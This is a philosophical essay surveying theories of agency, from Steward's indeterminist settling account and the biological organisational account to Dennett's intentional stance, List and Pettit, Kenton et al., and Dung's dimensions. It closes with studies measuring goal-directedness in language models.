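Kim raised a version of the exclusion problem against top-down causation, which is that the underlying conditions already seem sufficient to cause the effect. Steward's answer relies on the idea of coincidence. When she types a paragraph, her fingers must find the right keys, her eyes must stay on the screen, she must keep her balance, and her thoughts must reach her hands in the right order. We could trace each of these events to earlier events in her body, but we would still need to know why those earlier events occurred together, and the same question would arise about any events before them.

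Steward compares this with Aristotle's story of a man who goes to a well and meets the ruffians who kill him. Even if we could fully explain why the man was there and why the ruffians were there, their meeting could still be a coincidence. The events involved in typing do not come together by coincidence, so she concludes that something at a higher level must coordinate them.

An animal's parts do need coordinating, but it isn't clear that the whole animal has to do it. The hands of a watch keep time together because a watchmaker connected their wheels, not because the watch as a whole moves them. Evolution and growth could similarly have produced a nervous system in which some parts coordinate others. Steward might reply that this explains how the coordination arose, not what maintains it now. But she would still have to show that parts of the nervous system could not maintain it between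 them.

Top-down causation also doesn't imply a two-way power to act or refrain. A whirlpool carries drops of water round in a pattern we can describe only by referring to the whole, but it has no power to refrain. If a cat as a whole controls its neurons, its control might be as inevitable as the whirlpool's. So this sort of organisation may help explain how an animal could be a cause in its own right without explaining why it would have alternatives.

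### Whether the concept settles anything

In *AJP Book Note*, a review of Steward's book, Antony Eagle doubts that people share a single concept of agency. His own concept doesn't seem to him to commit him to settling in her strong sense. He thinks that when he acts, anything else that settles the outcome must do so *through* his action rather than bypass it. This is compatible with determinism. For example, earlier events might have settled that a mouse would die, but only through a cat's catching it.

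Steward replies to such doubts that a concept, as she uses the term, is a way of sorting things that guides how people think, whether or not they can put it into words. A child may insist that human beings are not animals and still expect both to breathe, eat and feel pain. Steward cites studies of infants as evidence that people distinguish agents from other things in this way, so Eagle's report about his own concept doesn't refute her. But she still has to show that this concept of an agent includes the denial of determinism, and not only the idea that animals move themselves.

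Eagle's second objection is that even if she is right that people think of animals as settling matters, it doesn't follow that animals do settle them. Before Darwin, people often saw correctly that many animals were well adapted to their surroundings but wrongly inferred that someone must have designed them. Similarly, we may be right to call animals agents but wrong to think that acting requires an open future.

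Steward thinks we should trust our way of thinking about animals until someone gives us a reason not to. It probably evolved because it was useful, and the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals really do work differently from inanimate things. This is plausible, but the difference need not involve indeterminism. A gazelle that expects a lion to chase it will do better than one that treats the lion like a rock, whether or not determinism is true.

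In the title of a 2013 article responding to Steward, Neil Levy asks whether we are agents at all. The question threatens the fifth step of her argument. It is obvious that people and cats act in the ordinary sense of the word. But if acting means settling what nothing has settled before, we cannot tell that a cat acts just by seeing it walk across a room. The argument needs "act" to mean the same thing throughout, so the more Steward builds into the word to support her first step, the less obvious the fifth becomes.

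She says that if a physicist proved determinism beyond doubt, she would withdraw her claim that agency requires indeterminism rather than conclude that we are not agents. That seems sensible, but it means she is more certain that animals act than that acting is settling, which is roughly what Eagle believes. It also makes her argument weaker evidence against determinism, since someone who finds determinism plausible can give up the first step without waiting for proof.

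### Arguing from action to physics

Many people will suspect that the argument is wrong, because it seems to refute a theory in physics by thinking about the word "act". Steward replies that physicists may one day show that determinism is true, but she denies that only they can answer the question. Determinism concerns everything that happens, including revolutions and stock market crashes. Physics could account for all of it only if the facts of physics determined all the other facts, and she considers that a disputed claim in metaphysics, not a result of physics.

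In the interview, she says that she is a physical thing and is not exempt from any law of nature. She questions whether the laws determine what she does or only limit it. The rules of chess, for example, apply to every move in a game, but they don't determine which legal move a player makes.

Law suggests that we could support determinism by generalising from past successes. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers often find that another planet, which obeys the same laws, is pulling on it. Perhaps we would find similar explanations everywhere if we looked hard enough. Steward answers that planets are a special case. She uses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a hundred-dollar bill caught by the wind in St Mark's Square, where no one can predict where the bill will land. She compares generalising from planets to everything with someone in England in the year 750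 drawing conclusions about the skin colour of all human beings from the people around them.

Steward is right that the success of astronomy does not establish determinism. The banknote is little evidence against determinism, since its path could depend on thousands of small air currents that nobody has measured. These replies show that her conclusion does not conflict with anything physicists have proved, but she still needs the first and fifth steps of the argument to support it.

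Steward's account of agency requires the future to be open in the bodies of animals when they act, and in a way that gives the animal control over what happens. Indeterminism elsewhere in the universe would not be enough. If the only undetermined events were decays of atoms in distant stars, every movement of a cat could still be inevitable.

### Substantive autonomy

Steward tries to explain what gives animals their power, while Murat Baç largely just claims that they have it. In *Causal Determinants, Reasons, and Substantive Autonomy* (*Problemos*, 2007), he uses "substantive autonomy" to mean the minimal capacity to initiate action. He calls it a basic fact about all animals that can initiate action, and he thinks philosophers have overlooked it because they concentrate on people who weigh reasons.

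Baç's examples involve almost no thought. A sitting man crosses his legs without noticing. A duck swimming on a pond changes direction although nothing around it seems to have caught its attention. He contrasts these movements with a knee jerk or a facial tic, which a person can't prevent. He claims that no one could predict an animal's next spontaneous movement even from a complete description of its physical condition. His reason is that an action has an internal connection with what the agent intends by it. He adds that the agent gives its reasons their weight only in the moment of acting, an idea he takes from Robert Nozick.

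The examples do not support such a strong claim. We may see no reason for the duck to turn, but it could have felt a slight current or been following a search pattern. Even if its turn had no sufficient cause, that would not make the duck autonomous. A robot vacuum cleaner could be built to change direction whenever a small radioactive sample inside it emits a particle. As far as physicists know, nobody could predict its next turn even from a full description of its condition, but Baç would presumably not call it autonomous.

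Baç excludes trees and pre-programmed robots because he thinks animals have a very simple kind of intentionality, meaning that their states are about something, as a dog's wanting is about a bone. That would distinguish the duck from the robot, but he does not explain why having such states should free an animal's movements from physical determination. Frankfurt's spider might have such states and still take every step inevitably.

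Baç accepts that the power to decide is rather mysterious, and he expects physiology and psychology to help explain it. So he claims only that we should recognise substantive autonomy before we have an explanation, not that nothing could ever explain it. That is reasonable if we need only recognise that ducks and people start some of their own movements. It is much less reasonable if we must also accept that nothing physical determines those movements, because seeing a duck turn on a pond gives us no evidence of that.

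## Self-maintaining life as the ground of agency

A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart. Many biologists and philosophers of biology think that this makes it an agent. If they are right, acting requires neither a will nor a mind, and self-maintenance explains why bacteria can act and acid can't. Philosophers call this view the organisational account of agency. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set it out at length in *Biological Autonomy* (2015).

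### How a cell keeps itself going

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, traces the process in a free-living cell. Metabolism supplies the cell with proteins, lipids and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into their working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. To maintain that composition, the cell must let nutrients in and waste out through its membrane. The membrane consists of lipids and proteins that metabolism makes, so metabolism and the membrane depend on each other.

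A cell's membrane and enzymes are constraints, meaning structures that channel a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for instance, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. A water pipe is also a constraint, but the water does not make the pipe. In a cell, each constraint depends on others for its existence and helps to produce others, which is called organisational closure. The cell is still open to its surroundings, since its parts decay and it has to take in matter and energy to replace them.

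Unlike a stone, a cell exists only as long as it keeps working, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. In a passage that Fulda quotes in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Moreno and Mossio say that maintaining the whole organisation is the goal, and that the conditions of the system's existence are the norm for its activity. By this standard, a membrane pump that lets in too much salt is faulty, whether or not a biologist ever observes it.

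The cell also depends on its surroundings. A bacterium that needs sugar has to find some, so it compares the concentration from one moment to the next and changes how it swims. Moreno and Mossio reserve the word "agency" for this part of the process, in which the cell regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to its own benefit. On their view, a bacterium acts when it swims towards food but not when it makes new membrane.

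### Three conditions for an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from an everyday description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They draw three conditions from this description: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because we have an interest in grouping them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots are usually individuals only in this sense, or because somebody put the parts together. They argue that an agent can't get its identity this way, because an observer who draws the boundary is also an agent, whose own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end.

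This regress shows only that some agents must mark themselves off without help, not that all of them must. The series could end with us, since we draw our own boundaries and might then draw the robot's.

Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does, and does not merely suffer the effects of outside forces. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a system that modulates its own interactions with its environment, whether or not it supplies most of the energy for them. The wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird's flight, but the bird still seems to be flying somewhere, because it uses slight movements of its wings to control what the wind does to it. Like Burge, Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole system to do the modulating, not just a part of it.

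Normativity means that the system regulates its activity in relation to norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes the membrane that separates it from the water, it changes how it swims, and its swimming can go wrong. For example, some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble food but that they cannot digest.

A candle flame helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and draws in fresh air. If this stops, the flame goes out. But the flame does not produce the wick or the wax, and although conditions can be better or worse for its survival, it does not regulate anything in response to them. When the wax runs low, for example, the flame shrinks but does not adjust how it uses the wax.

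A thermostat, by contrast, regulates very well but produces none of its parts, and we decide whether the boiler counts as one of them. The thermostat also has no stake in the temperature, which is why Burge's criterion excluded it too.

### Everything alive, or everything with this organisation

In 2024, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé extended agency to all the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive. Unlike Moreno, they count the cell's inner processes as agency. For example, when a cell's membrane begins to harden, the cell adds more lipids with unsaturated fatty acids, which make the membrane more fluid. Another example is the human body's turnover of ATP, the molecule that carries energy to where cells need it. The body turns over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP an hour at rest and up to 30 kilograms an hour during hard exercise. It contains only small amounts at any time, so each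 molecule has to be recharged thousands of times a day.

They distinguish five levels of agency:

1. the basic processes of life, such as metabolism
2. growth towards maturity
3. directed behaviour, such as a bacterium's swimming up a gradient
4. flexible behaviour, as when a lion changes its approach during a hunt
5. action on a goal conceived in advance, which is largely confined to human beings

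A lion that has eaten does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow, but a person can plan a shopping trip.

They define agency as the activity of an *organism* in maintaining its life and dealing with its environment, which restricts agency to living things. Their claim that "there is no life without agency" would not do this alone, just as "there is no fire without heat" does not restrict heat to fires. By this definition, a machine is not an agent, however it behaves. The reason they give is that machines do not maintain and organise themselves, but a machine that did so would still have to count as an organism to count as an agent.

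Rosslenbroich and colleagues' view also makes it hard to say which events involving an organism are not its actions. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a kitten is not acting when its mother brings it closer to warm it. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reply that the kitten likes being there and could run away if it is old enough. They say that even a cat falling off a roof is acting, since it turns over to land on its feet. The turning does look like an action, but the falling is not one, and a theory of agency should be able to distinguish them.

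Barandiaran and colleagues took their conditions for agency from simple living systems but left out the biological details. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They say explicitly that this definition is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk makes the same observation and uses the conditions to ask whether groups of people, or people together with their machines, could be agents in their own right.

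Moreno and Mossio would call any adaptive system with organisational closure alive because of how it is organised. On both of these views, the living things we know are agents because they have a certain organisation, and anything else with that organisation would also be an agent. Only Rosslenbroich and colleagues restrict agency to life as such.

### Why an algorithm might not be an agent

Jaeger uses the organisational account to argue that no algorithm is an agent:

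1. An agent sets its own goals.
2. Only something that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own, the first of which is to go on existing.
3. An algorithm does not make or maintain itself. People supply its instructions, its data, its objective and the computer that runs it.
4. So an algorithm is not an agent. It works on behalf of one.

Jaeger adds that a computer keeps software and hardware as separate as possible, while a cell closely intertwines them. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read and copy those genes. The enzymes also have to fold, and how they fold depends on the state of the whole cell and is not encoded in the genome. He thinks an algorithm is therefore confined to a "small world", in which somebody has already defined every problem. A bacterium lives in a "large world" and has to tell food from poison with scarce and sometimes misleading information.

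The third premise is easy to accept if "algorithm" means a sequence of operations, but we should compare a cell with a physical computer while it is running the program. A DNA sequence, like a sequence of operations, does not act, and nobody concludes from this that bacteria don't act. Jaeger's argument survives because he can still say that the computer does not make its own chips, but it now rests on self-production rather than on the abstractness of software.

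The second premise is more doubtful. A goal can come from outside an agent and still be the agent's own. A border collie wants to herd sheep because people bred its ancestors to herd, but the desire is the dog's. Jaeger could reply that a collie has to be alive before breeders can shape what it wants. That is fair, but it assumes the link between self-maintenance and having goals, which is what needs support.

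Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also conclude that a machine's apparent agency is really that of its makers. They point out that we would have to decide who judges whether the machine had succeeded. If only its makers can, the standard of success is theirs. They restrict minimal agency to cells. A virus doesn't qualify because it cannot produce any behaviour without a host, and an ecosystem doesn't because it contains agents but is not itself an agent.

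Two of their reasons would rule out more than today's machines. One is that every organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start without a parent flame. But the first cells on Earth did not come from earlier cells, and Davidson's replica already gave reason to doubt that ancestry alone determines what a thing can do now.

The other reason is that life depends on its particular materials. A hammer can be made of wood or steel, but Soto and Sonnenschein think that what organisms do is inseparable from DNA, proteins and membranes. This may be true of all the life we know without ruling out other materials that could sustain themselves in a similar way. Soto and Sonnenschein say only that machine agency is unlikely.

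### A machine that made itself

Jaeger comes closest to excluding machines from agency in principle when he defines a machine as a mechanism whose purpose an outside agent has imposed on it. If agents must have goals of their own, then by definition no machine can be an agent. But if engineers built a device that produced its own parts and pursued its own continued existence, it would stop being a machine in Jaeger's sense, and his definition would give us no reason to deny that it acted.

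He more or less accepts this. He says that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to its own specifications. Engineers would need a new kind of computer architecture that does not separate hardware from software, and much more flexible materials than they have now. He expects that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, report that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, so this is a distant prospect even with biological materials. But a cell that chemists assembled would be both an artefact and, on the organisational account, an agent.

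Self-production inside a computer is a less clear case. Programmers have long written simulations in which patterns copy themselves, and Jaeger grants that programmers can simulate at least some of the dynamics of closure. He cites mathematical arguments that such a simulation must leave something out. He also says that an algorithm spends no energy on continuing to exist, because we can store it, erase it and load it again. But microbiologists freeze bacteria for years and revive them, so the fact that we can store an algorithm does not show much. The better reason to deny that a simulated cell maintains itself is that it does nothing to maintain the computer that keeps it in existence.

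Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to large language models in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024). The models fail the individuality condition because they do not sustain themselves, and the normativity condition because their developers define the function that training optimises. They come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, because a model feeds its own output back into itself and, when developers connect it to tools, can partly shape the situation it will respond to next. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts these findings and stresses that such systems depend on people for their existence and upkeep.

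Dependence alone should not count against them, since a newborn baby depends on people too. The difference is that the baby itself uses the food its parents provide to grow and replace its cells.

### Jaeger's forecasts

Jaeger also predicted what AI systems would be able to do, and these predictions could be wrong even if he is right about what agency is. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. By 2026, AI agents were writing and running programs, using online services and working for hours without anyone approving each step. People still built the computers and paid for the electricity, but they did not mediate every effect the agents had.

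Jaeger also thought that algorithms could not deal with ambiguity or compete with us on ill-defined problems. This prediction has not held up well, since language models can now explain a pun and make a sensible guess at what a vague request means. Jaeger would call this mimicry, and perhaps it is, but a prediction about performance should be judged by performance.

His forecast that general intelligence is not imminent is harder to check, because his definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. A system could outperform people at every task and still not qualify. Likewise, progress in AI does not refute his claim about agency, because a program that gets better at booking flights does not make any more of its own parts.

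### From staying alive to having goals

The link between self-maintenance and goals is the weakest part of the organisational account. A hurricane also keeps itself going, by drawing up warm, moist air. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) says that hurricanes "just are", whereas living things have goals. But the account then has to explain why self-maintenance gives a cell a goal if it doesn't give a hurricane one. A cell must take in food to survive, but a hurricane must stay over warm water in the same sense, and nobody thinks it has done something wrong when it reaches land.

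Defenders can answer that the cell regulates itself. When its food runs out, it switches to another kind or swims elsewhere. This difference makes talk of goals much more natural, but the thermostat regulates too. So the account has to say that neither self-maintenance nor regulation is enough on its own, and that a system has a goal when it regulates itself in ways that maintain it. That fits our judgments about all three cases, but it doesn't explain why the combination should produce a goal.

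Organisms also do things that do not keep them alive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If its only goal were its own survival, the sting would be a mistake. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by their benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. That seems right, but then at least some of the bee's goals come from natural selection among its ancestors and not from how the bee maintains itself. The self-maintaining system could instead be the whole colony, but then the colony, rather than the bee that stung, would seem to be the agent.

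Human beings are even harder to explain on this account, which began with bacteria and seems to explain them best. When a committee member raises her arm to vote, this does nothing to help her survive. Some defenders try to show that every purpose ultimately serves self-maintenance, but this is hard to believe about a vote to approve a meeting's minutes. Others accept that some purposes do not serve self-maintenance. They can still claim that only self-maintaining beings can have purposes, but they then need a separate explanation of what makes voting her purpose.

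### Fulda's two tests

Fulda thinks a scientific account of agency must do two things. It must identify which physical arrangement makes something an agent, without using words such as "goal" that already assume agency. He calls this causal location. The account must also show that goals explain something that physical causes alone leave out, which he calls explanatory indispensability.

The organisational account passes the first test, since biologists can describe closure in chemical terms. Fulda argues that it fails the second. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and right if it jumped right. The goal of catching the gazelle explains this whole pattern, including the turns the cheetah never has to make. We can also use the goal to judge which turns are appropriate. Helping to keep the cheetah alive is one of the chase's effects, and we can't work out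 from that effect what the cheetah would have done if the gazelle had jumped the other way.

He also objects that an animal can have a goal that its life does not depend on. An animal may try to catch an insect and miss, or its body may run slightly too hot for a while. In both cases something has gone wrong, but the animal survives. A defender can reply that catching insects keeps such animals alive, even if no particular insect does. This reply handles the missed insect reasonably well, but it does not answer the point about the cheetah.

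Fulda's solution is to first define agency by how an organism responds to its surroundings in pursuit of its goals, without asking what goes on inside it. He then uses organisational closure to explain how living things do this. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey and water are made of different molecules, yet physicists can study how both flow without describing every molecule.

This may be good scientific practice, but it weakens closure as a ground for restricting agency. If agency is a pattern of behaviour, closure may be only one way of producing it. A guided missile, for example, turns left when its target does. Fulda excludes missiles because their designers gave them their goals. But the pattern of behaviour does not show where a goal came from, so he seems to need either something like self-maintenance or a better explanation of what makes a goal the system's own. Babcock and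 McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, appeal to hierarchical control instead.

### The comparison with vitalism

In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete small larva. He did not see how any machine could do this and came to believe that something non-physical, which he called entelechy, directed the growth of living things. This was a form of vitalism, the view that life requires a special force or principle. Biologists abandoned vitalism as they learned how genes and chemical signals guide an embryo.

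The organisational account does not add a vital force to the cell, and Rosslenbroich and colleagues say that modern biology does not need one. But López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that one can repeat the vitalists' mistake without believing in such a force. If we say that agency appears when matter comes alive, without explaining how it could develop gradually from simpler organised matter, we risk what they call "descriptive vitalism", in which the word "agency" only labels what we wanted to understand. They do not object to Denis Walsh's "methodological vitalism", which gives organisms a role in explanations but makes no claim about a vital substance.

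They direct the warning at Moreno and Mossio, among others. This looks unfair, because Moreno and Mossio describe in detail how an agent is organised. Fulda criticises them for the opposite reason, that they reduce agency to physical causes. The warning fits Rosslenbroich and colleagues better. They describe many mechanisms, but they call agency a primary property of living things and say biologists should start from it, not reduce it to molecules, energy or information.

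López-Díaz and Gershenson propose that agency begins when a self-maintaining system also anticipates, adjusting how it interacts with its environment according to what may happen next. On this view, a cell could repair itself, and even have the goal of staying viable, without being an agent. They want researchers to specify what organisation and what experimental interventions would count for or against calling a cell or an artificial system an agent.

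Explaining agency in this way conflicts with the view that agency is basic. If a bacterium's swimming towards sugar consists in chemical processes that maintain one another, we can say why bacteria act and acid doesn't, but the bacterium's agency is then made up of those processes. Jaeger resists this conclusion. He holds that organisms obey the laws of physics but are not reducible to physics and chemistry, because those laws do not fully determine which constraints a cell will build and nobody could predict the cell's behaviour from them.

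But the laws alone do not determine the course of a river either, since it also depends on the shape of the land and where the rain fell. Unpredictability does not give a cell a basic power, just as it did not make the robot vacuum cleaner autonomous. Soto and Sonnenschein quote a stronger claim by Mossio and Moreno, that closure is a distinct level of causation operating in addition to physical laws. If that were true, a cell might have an emergent power to act, as O'Connor thinks a person does. However, the cycle of membrane and metabolism does not show that it is true, because each step is a chemical process.

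## Accounts of agency that exclude no kind of being

On the organisational account, a thermostat does not act, partly because it makes none of its own parts. Many philosophers and AI researchers think that what a system is made of and how it came to exist are irrelevant to whether it is an agent. On their view, anything that behaves in the right way, or has the right internal organisation, is an agent, whether it consists of cells, circuits or people. They still exclude acid, which Hyman counts as an agent, but because of what it fails to do rather than because it isn't alive.

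On these accounts, agency is also not basic, because being an agent consists in a pattern of behaviour or a way of processing information.

### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could calculate it from the physics of the circuits. We could study the program and assume that the computer runs it correctly. Or we could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and work out its best move. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017) quotes his description of it as treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent".

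The first two methods are hopeless for someone playing chess against a good program, but any competent player can predict that the program will take an undefended queen. Dennett called a thing an intentional system if we can successfully adopt the intentional stance towards it. In a passage in Stich (2011), *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he added that success is a practical matter and does not depend on whether the thing *really* has beliefs.

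The thermostat seems to pass this test too easily. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett says we could explain that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Explanations like this would give us correct predictions, but we could make the same predictions by knowing how the switch works. Bennett proposes a stricter test, which requires talk of beliefs and desires to unify facts that a mechanistic description would leave unconnected. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and its physiology alone probably wouldn't show us what these have in common. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so it fails Bennett's test.

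AI researchers have tried to make successful prediction precise. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 that behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it is the best way to reach that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) tests such definitions on odd cases. A stone that craved cheese would already be doing the best it could, since it can't move. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the stone because they do not count goals that a system cannot affect. But suppose a mouse is in a maze where every path leads into a black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how we model its choices.

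They also ask whether an ordinary mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness means measuring how well a formal model fits a system, and that the result is not objective. This seems right about *which* goal a system has, at least in many cases. But we can be confident that a mouse is looking for something and that a stone isn't, even if we are unsure whether the mouse wants cheese or food in general.

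### A robot and a committee

Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than successful prediction. In *Group Agency* (2011), quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), they say an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and a capacity to process these states and intervene when the two kinds of state do not match. Their example is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. When a cylinder falls over, the robot rolls up to it and sets it upright.

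The robot's states also have to fit its surroundings, each other and its actions. Laukyte gives the example of a thermostat that registers 15 degrees, has a target of 25, and responds by setting the temperature to 10. Unless it is broken, we can't make sense of it as an agent. A thermostat that works normally seems to meet the requirement.

These conditions don't require an agent to have only one body. Suppose a committee of three will rent an office only if it is both cheap enough and large enough. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is cheap but too small, and Carla thinks it is large but too expensive. One majority thinks the office is cheap enough and another thinks it is large enough, but only Ann thinks they should rent it. If the committee followed the majority on every question, its views would contradict each other. It could avoid this by voting only on price and size and letting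 those votes settle whether to rent, but it would then rent an office that two of its members think it should not rent.

List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can have attitudes of its own. The example shows that we can't work out the committee's view on renting just by asking what most members think about it. However, the committee's view still consists in the members' votes and the procedure for combining them, so the committee could be an agent without being a basic one. The objection that only Ann, Ben and Carla act assumes that a whole and its parts can't both cause the same thing, which we already had good reason to doubt in the case of a person and her mental states.

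List and Pettit set further conditions for holding an agent responsible, including the ability to judge whether its options are good or bad. A committee can meet these conditions, but the robot can't.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but on their account it isn't trying to, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

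They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but because of some ice it ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time, and otherwise slides the opposite way. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

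If the mouse chooses left, it has only a 0.3 chance of ending up on the right, where the cheese is. If the ice then changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that learns this and wants the cheese will start choosing left, because that now gives it a better chance of ending up on the right. If it keeps choosing right, either it doesn't want the cheese or it can't adapt.

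This criterion has an advantage over asking only whether a system's behaviour is good for reaching a goal, since the rock would pass that test. But the system must also have a chance to find out about the change, because a person who doesn't know about the ice would keep choosing right too.

Suppose we alter the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because it does not adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat on its own as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program that learned by trial and error and then stopped learning is generally not an agent, but its training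 process is. They add that we often need to include the creation process to detect goal-directed behaviour.

Including a device's design history may help us predict what the device will do, but it does not seem to make the device an agent. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test, but only because the plumber does. Similarly, the thermostat's history shows that its designers were agents, but it shouldn't count when we ask whether the thermostat itself acts.

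The same reasoning creates a difficulty for simple organisms. If sugar became poisonous, natural selection might eventually produce bacteria that avoided it, but a bacterium alive today might keep swimming towards it until it died. It would be like the thermostat in that respect, although it might adapt to other changes.

### Degrees of agency along five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks we learn more by asking in what ways and to what degree something is an agent than by asking whether it is one (*Understanding Artificial Agency*, 2024). He profiles each system along five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a bacterium, a chatbot that can only produce text, and an adult human.

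| Dimension | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states and keeping to them despite disturbance | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy: starting its own activity, and learning | Minimal | None, as it waits for a prompt | High |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without a go-between | Yes | None | High |
| Planning: choosing steps now for the sake of later ones | None | Very limited | High |
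| Intentionality: acting for reasons it can reflect on | None | Unsettled | High |

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A person has more agency than a bacterium. If the chatbot can plan a little, neither it nor the bacterium has more agency, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

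Dung keeps one threshold, which is that a system without even minimal goal-directedness, such as a table or a pocket calculator, isn't an agent at all. Saying that the calculator wants to get its sums right wouldn't help us predict anything, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A robot that moves entirely at random wouldn't be an agent either, even though it starts its own movements and affects the world.

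Dung doesn't tie agency to biology, partly because doing so would mean denying agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being, which he finds implausible. He also assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that ruled them out couldn't describe the differences between AI systems. This is a good reason for AI researchers to use his framework, but it doesn't give people who think that only living things act a reason to change their minds.

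### Language models under these criteria

AI researchers now routinely call language models connected to tools "agents". In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a conference of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) notes that this usage often does not presuppose that the systems have subjective experience or robust moral responsibility.

Language models do fairly well on Dennett's criterion. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool we have for explaining their behaviour, and that people who experiment on them already talk in terms of beliefs and goals. Dai thinks it is reasonable to say that language models also meet List and Pettit's conditions. A model's internal activity represents the current conversation, its motivation comes from its training and the user's prompt, and it acts by producing text. The claim about motivation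 is the most questionable, since being asked to do something is different from wanting to do it.

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives a less clear result. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, which suggests that only the training process is an agent. But Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents partly because they usually adapt when told that their actions will have different effects. If a language model also changes what it does when told this, it seems to meet the criterion even if we ignore its history.

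Connecting a model to tools increases its efficacy, and letting it work without new instructions increases its autonomy, both of which are dimensions of agency in Dung's account. Whether a model has intentionality is still disputed, because it can produce text about its reasons even if it did not act for those reasons.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as:

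(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 14 centimetres, and full use of its abilities would give 18. If the model's tower is 17 centimetres tall, its score is 0.75.

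The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using height measurements that were typically off by about a tenth. It could measure each block any number of times. To test how well the models measured, the researchers separately had them estimate one block's height.

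Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output included a note that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

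The tested models were available in the spring of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the smaller tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and score it too high for goal-directedness. More importantly, the score was not designed to show whether something is an agent. A working thermostat does everything it can do, so it would presumably score 1, but that would not make it more of an agent than a model that scores 0.6.

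In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a fully visible grid. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring certain directions.

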